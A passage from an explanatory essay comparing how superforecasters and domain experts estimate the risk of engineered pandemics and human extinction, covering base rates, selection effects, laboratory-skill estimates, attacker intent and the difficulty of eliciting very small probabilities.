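He counted one attack. If attacks are independent, an average of 2.75 would produce one or none about 24% of the time, so the midpoints could easily have been right. The upper bounds look too high, because an average of 5.4 would produce one or none only about 3% of the time. This suggests that biosecurity experts lean towards pessimism, but the evidence is one count from one decade, with no superforecasters for comparison.

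Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Clancy cites a dissertation chapter by David Rhys Bernard, *Forecasting long-run causal effects* (2023), in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) checked geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear proliferation is the closer analogy to biological weapons because both depend on technical capacity and what governments want.

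The Active Site trial favoured the superforecasters, but it was a single result that came out low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop that year thought domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and that well-calibrated generalists can compete with them on some tasks.

In 2023, before FRI had scored any of the XPT's questions, Clancy estimated about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right about engineered pandemics, "especially about extinction risks". The AI results since then should probably lower that figure a little, at least for people who think AI will drive the risk.

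### Who becomes an expert

The XPT disagreement can't be only about viruses, because the experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for disasters from all causes combined. The experts gave a 20% chance that something would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 9%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such differences may come from basic beliefs about how fragile the world is.

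Clancy's explanation is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to become experts on them, and the work then provides little feedback to correct their pessimism. He sees no reason why excessive optimists should do well in forecasting tournaments, where mistakes soon show up in the scores. As evidence, he cites a question about the chance that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Beliefs about AI should have no bearing on natural disasters, so the worried group seems to be more pessimistic about catastrophes in general.

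One problem with this argument is that the worried group may have been closer to the truth. Over 77 years, 0.14% means one such disaster every 55,000 years, and 0.01% means one every 770,000 years. Geologists think the very largest volcanic eruptions happen every few tens of thousands of years. Nobody knows whether one would kill a tenth of humanity today, but 0.14% doesn't look obviously pessimistic.

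Forecasting tournaments also select people. If a rule that predicts no change beats most individuals, then people who expect little change will tend to do well and become superforecasters. Expecting little change is a skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it could become a bias over 80 years, or in a field that moves as fast as AI has.

Selection may also help explain why FRI's 2025 experts, many of them recruited through laboratories, agreed so closely with superforecasters, though they were forecasting a smaller disaster, which probably mattered too.

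The distinction between experts and superforecasters is sometimes unclear. Peter McCluskey, an XPT superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He was worried about AI himself, so he wasn't accusing the experts of alarmism.

### Base rates and knowledge of mechanisms

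Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened, while experts know more about how it might happen. Astral Codex Ten notes that the XPT's groups gave similar forecasts where there was good historical data, as with global warming, international health emergencies and, to a lesser extent, natural pandemics. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic.

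The case for base rates is that plausible mechanisms are easy to think of and usually lead to nothing. People have been describing routes to a terrible biological attack for decades, and the forecasts from Lugar's panel and the 2015 Delphi panel now look high. A forecaster who looked only at the historical record would have done better.

One objection to forecasting from base rates is that they are reliable only if conditions haven't changed. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks says that in 2022, perhaps one in a thousand proteins that researchers designed to bind to a chosen target worked in the laboratory. By 2025, with better AI tools, about half did. A small team can now do work that would have been hopeless a few years earlier, and the historical frequency of attacks doesn't reflect that change.

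But the same writer doesn't side with the most pessimistic experts. The article describes a Stanford project that used AI to design whole viruses of a kind that doesn't infect people. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a known virus. The writer concludes that AI can help people alter existing viruses but can't yet invent wholly new ones, so defence against pandemics of familiar viruses matters most. On this view, the past is a poor guide to how many people could cause an outbreak but a better guide to how bad it would be. That supports a raised risk of ordinary epidemics much more than a 1% chance of extinction.

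Near-term evidence might not settle the dispute. In FRI's later project on AI risk, the worried and sceptical participants differed by about 25 percentage points. They expected the answer to the best short-run question the project found to close about one point of that gap by 2030. Nobody has tried the same exercise on biological risk, where questions such as the result of a repeat of the Active Site trial might narrow the disagreement more.

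### Laboratory skill

Hands-on experience should give experts an advantage, because only people who have done the work know where it goes wrong, but experienced people disagree about how rare the skill is. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity*, Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with industry included. Michael Montague, who counted industry from the start, first estimated about 1,000 people in universities, then cut that to between 40 and 70 to allow for one especially difficult step. They mainly disagreed about how hard that step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

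These estimates differ about a hundredfold, a gap as large as the XPT's on extinction. In a model like Righetti's, risk is proportional to the number of capable people, so two laboratory specialists who agreed on everything else could still make forecasts a hundredfold apart.

Experience can also mislead people, as the virologists' forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues suggest. But this probably doesn't explain the gap in the XPT, because few of its biorisk experts worked in laboratory fields.

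### What attackers want

Many practitioners think bioweapons are rare for reasons that AI barely affects. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. Like many XPT forecasters, they think these weapons are difficult to make and impossible to aim. An attacker also can't control a virus's timing, or protect its own side without revealing the plan. People who want to cause harm usually choose something cheaper and more predictable, such as a bomb or a gun. AI makes those weapons easier to use too, so it may not make a virus any more attractive by comparison.

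The historical record supports lower estimates of the risk. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills doesn't necessarily lead to wanting to use a biological weapon.

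But scientists with doctorates may be a poor guide to everyone else, because they have careers to lose and have spent years in a profession devoted to medicine and research. If AI gave similar skills to the whole population, it would reach people who haven't gone through that selection, including the malicious people of average ability Dario Amodei worries about. Even a very low rate of intent would then matter. One attacker in 25 years among 250,000 scientists is about 0.16 per million people a year, and the same rate among 260 million American adults would mean about 40 attackers a year. That calculation rests on one case, and sending anthrax letters isn't the same as trying to start a pandemic, but it shows why sceptics and pessimists can draw different conclusions from the same record of few attacks.

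Olvera accepts that the danger could grow if economic upheavals give more people a grievance or automated laboratories reduce the skill an attack requires. She also argues that the public debate exaggerates the danger because the people who know most about it work in laboratories and government and rarely write about it, while advocacy groups have a reason to stress the worst cases. If she's right, the experts who are easy to recruit for a forecasting study are more worried than those who are hard to recruit. Her own interviewees may also be unrepresentative, since she chose them and doesn't report a survey.

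Different views about attackers' intent help explain why the gap is widest for extinction. A rational attacker, whether a state or a terrorist group with a cause, has no use for a weapon that kills everyone, so extinction would take either someone who wanted it or a very unlucky accident. Forecasters who think almost nobody wants extinction will give it a tiny probability, while those who think there are always a few such people will focus on whether technology might someday let them cause it.

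### Very small probabilities

Part of the hundredfold gap may come from how people use numbers. Superforecasters have practised telling 0.1% from 1%, while an expert may write 1% to mean "unlikely, but take it seriously". The change in answer format that moved public estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude shows that such figures may mean little to people who rarely use them. The superforecasters' 0.01% is also uncertain, since their median fell about tenfold during the tournament. Karger says that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

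In the same survey, the experts' median probability of extinction from natural pathogens was 0.01%, a hundred times lower than their 1% for engineered ones. They were evidently willing to give a very small probability when they believed it, which suggests that the 1% reflects a real difference between the two dangers rather than a habit of avoiding small numbers.

The superforecasters saw a smaller difference between natural pathogens (median 0.0018%) and engineered ones (0.01%). The two groups were therefore about five times apart on natural pathogens and a hundred times apart on engineered ones. Difficulty estimating small probabilities might explain the fivefold gap, but the rest of the hundredfold gap probably reflects what the experts believed engineering could do.

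Incentives can do little to improve such forecasts, because human survival to 2100 is only about 1.01 times as likely if the risk of extinction by then is 0.01% as it is if the risk is 1%. When FRI published its scores in 2025, it said it was working on better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts.
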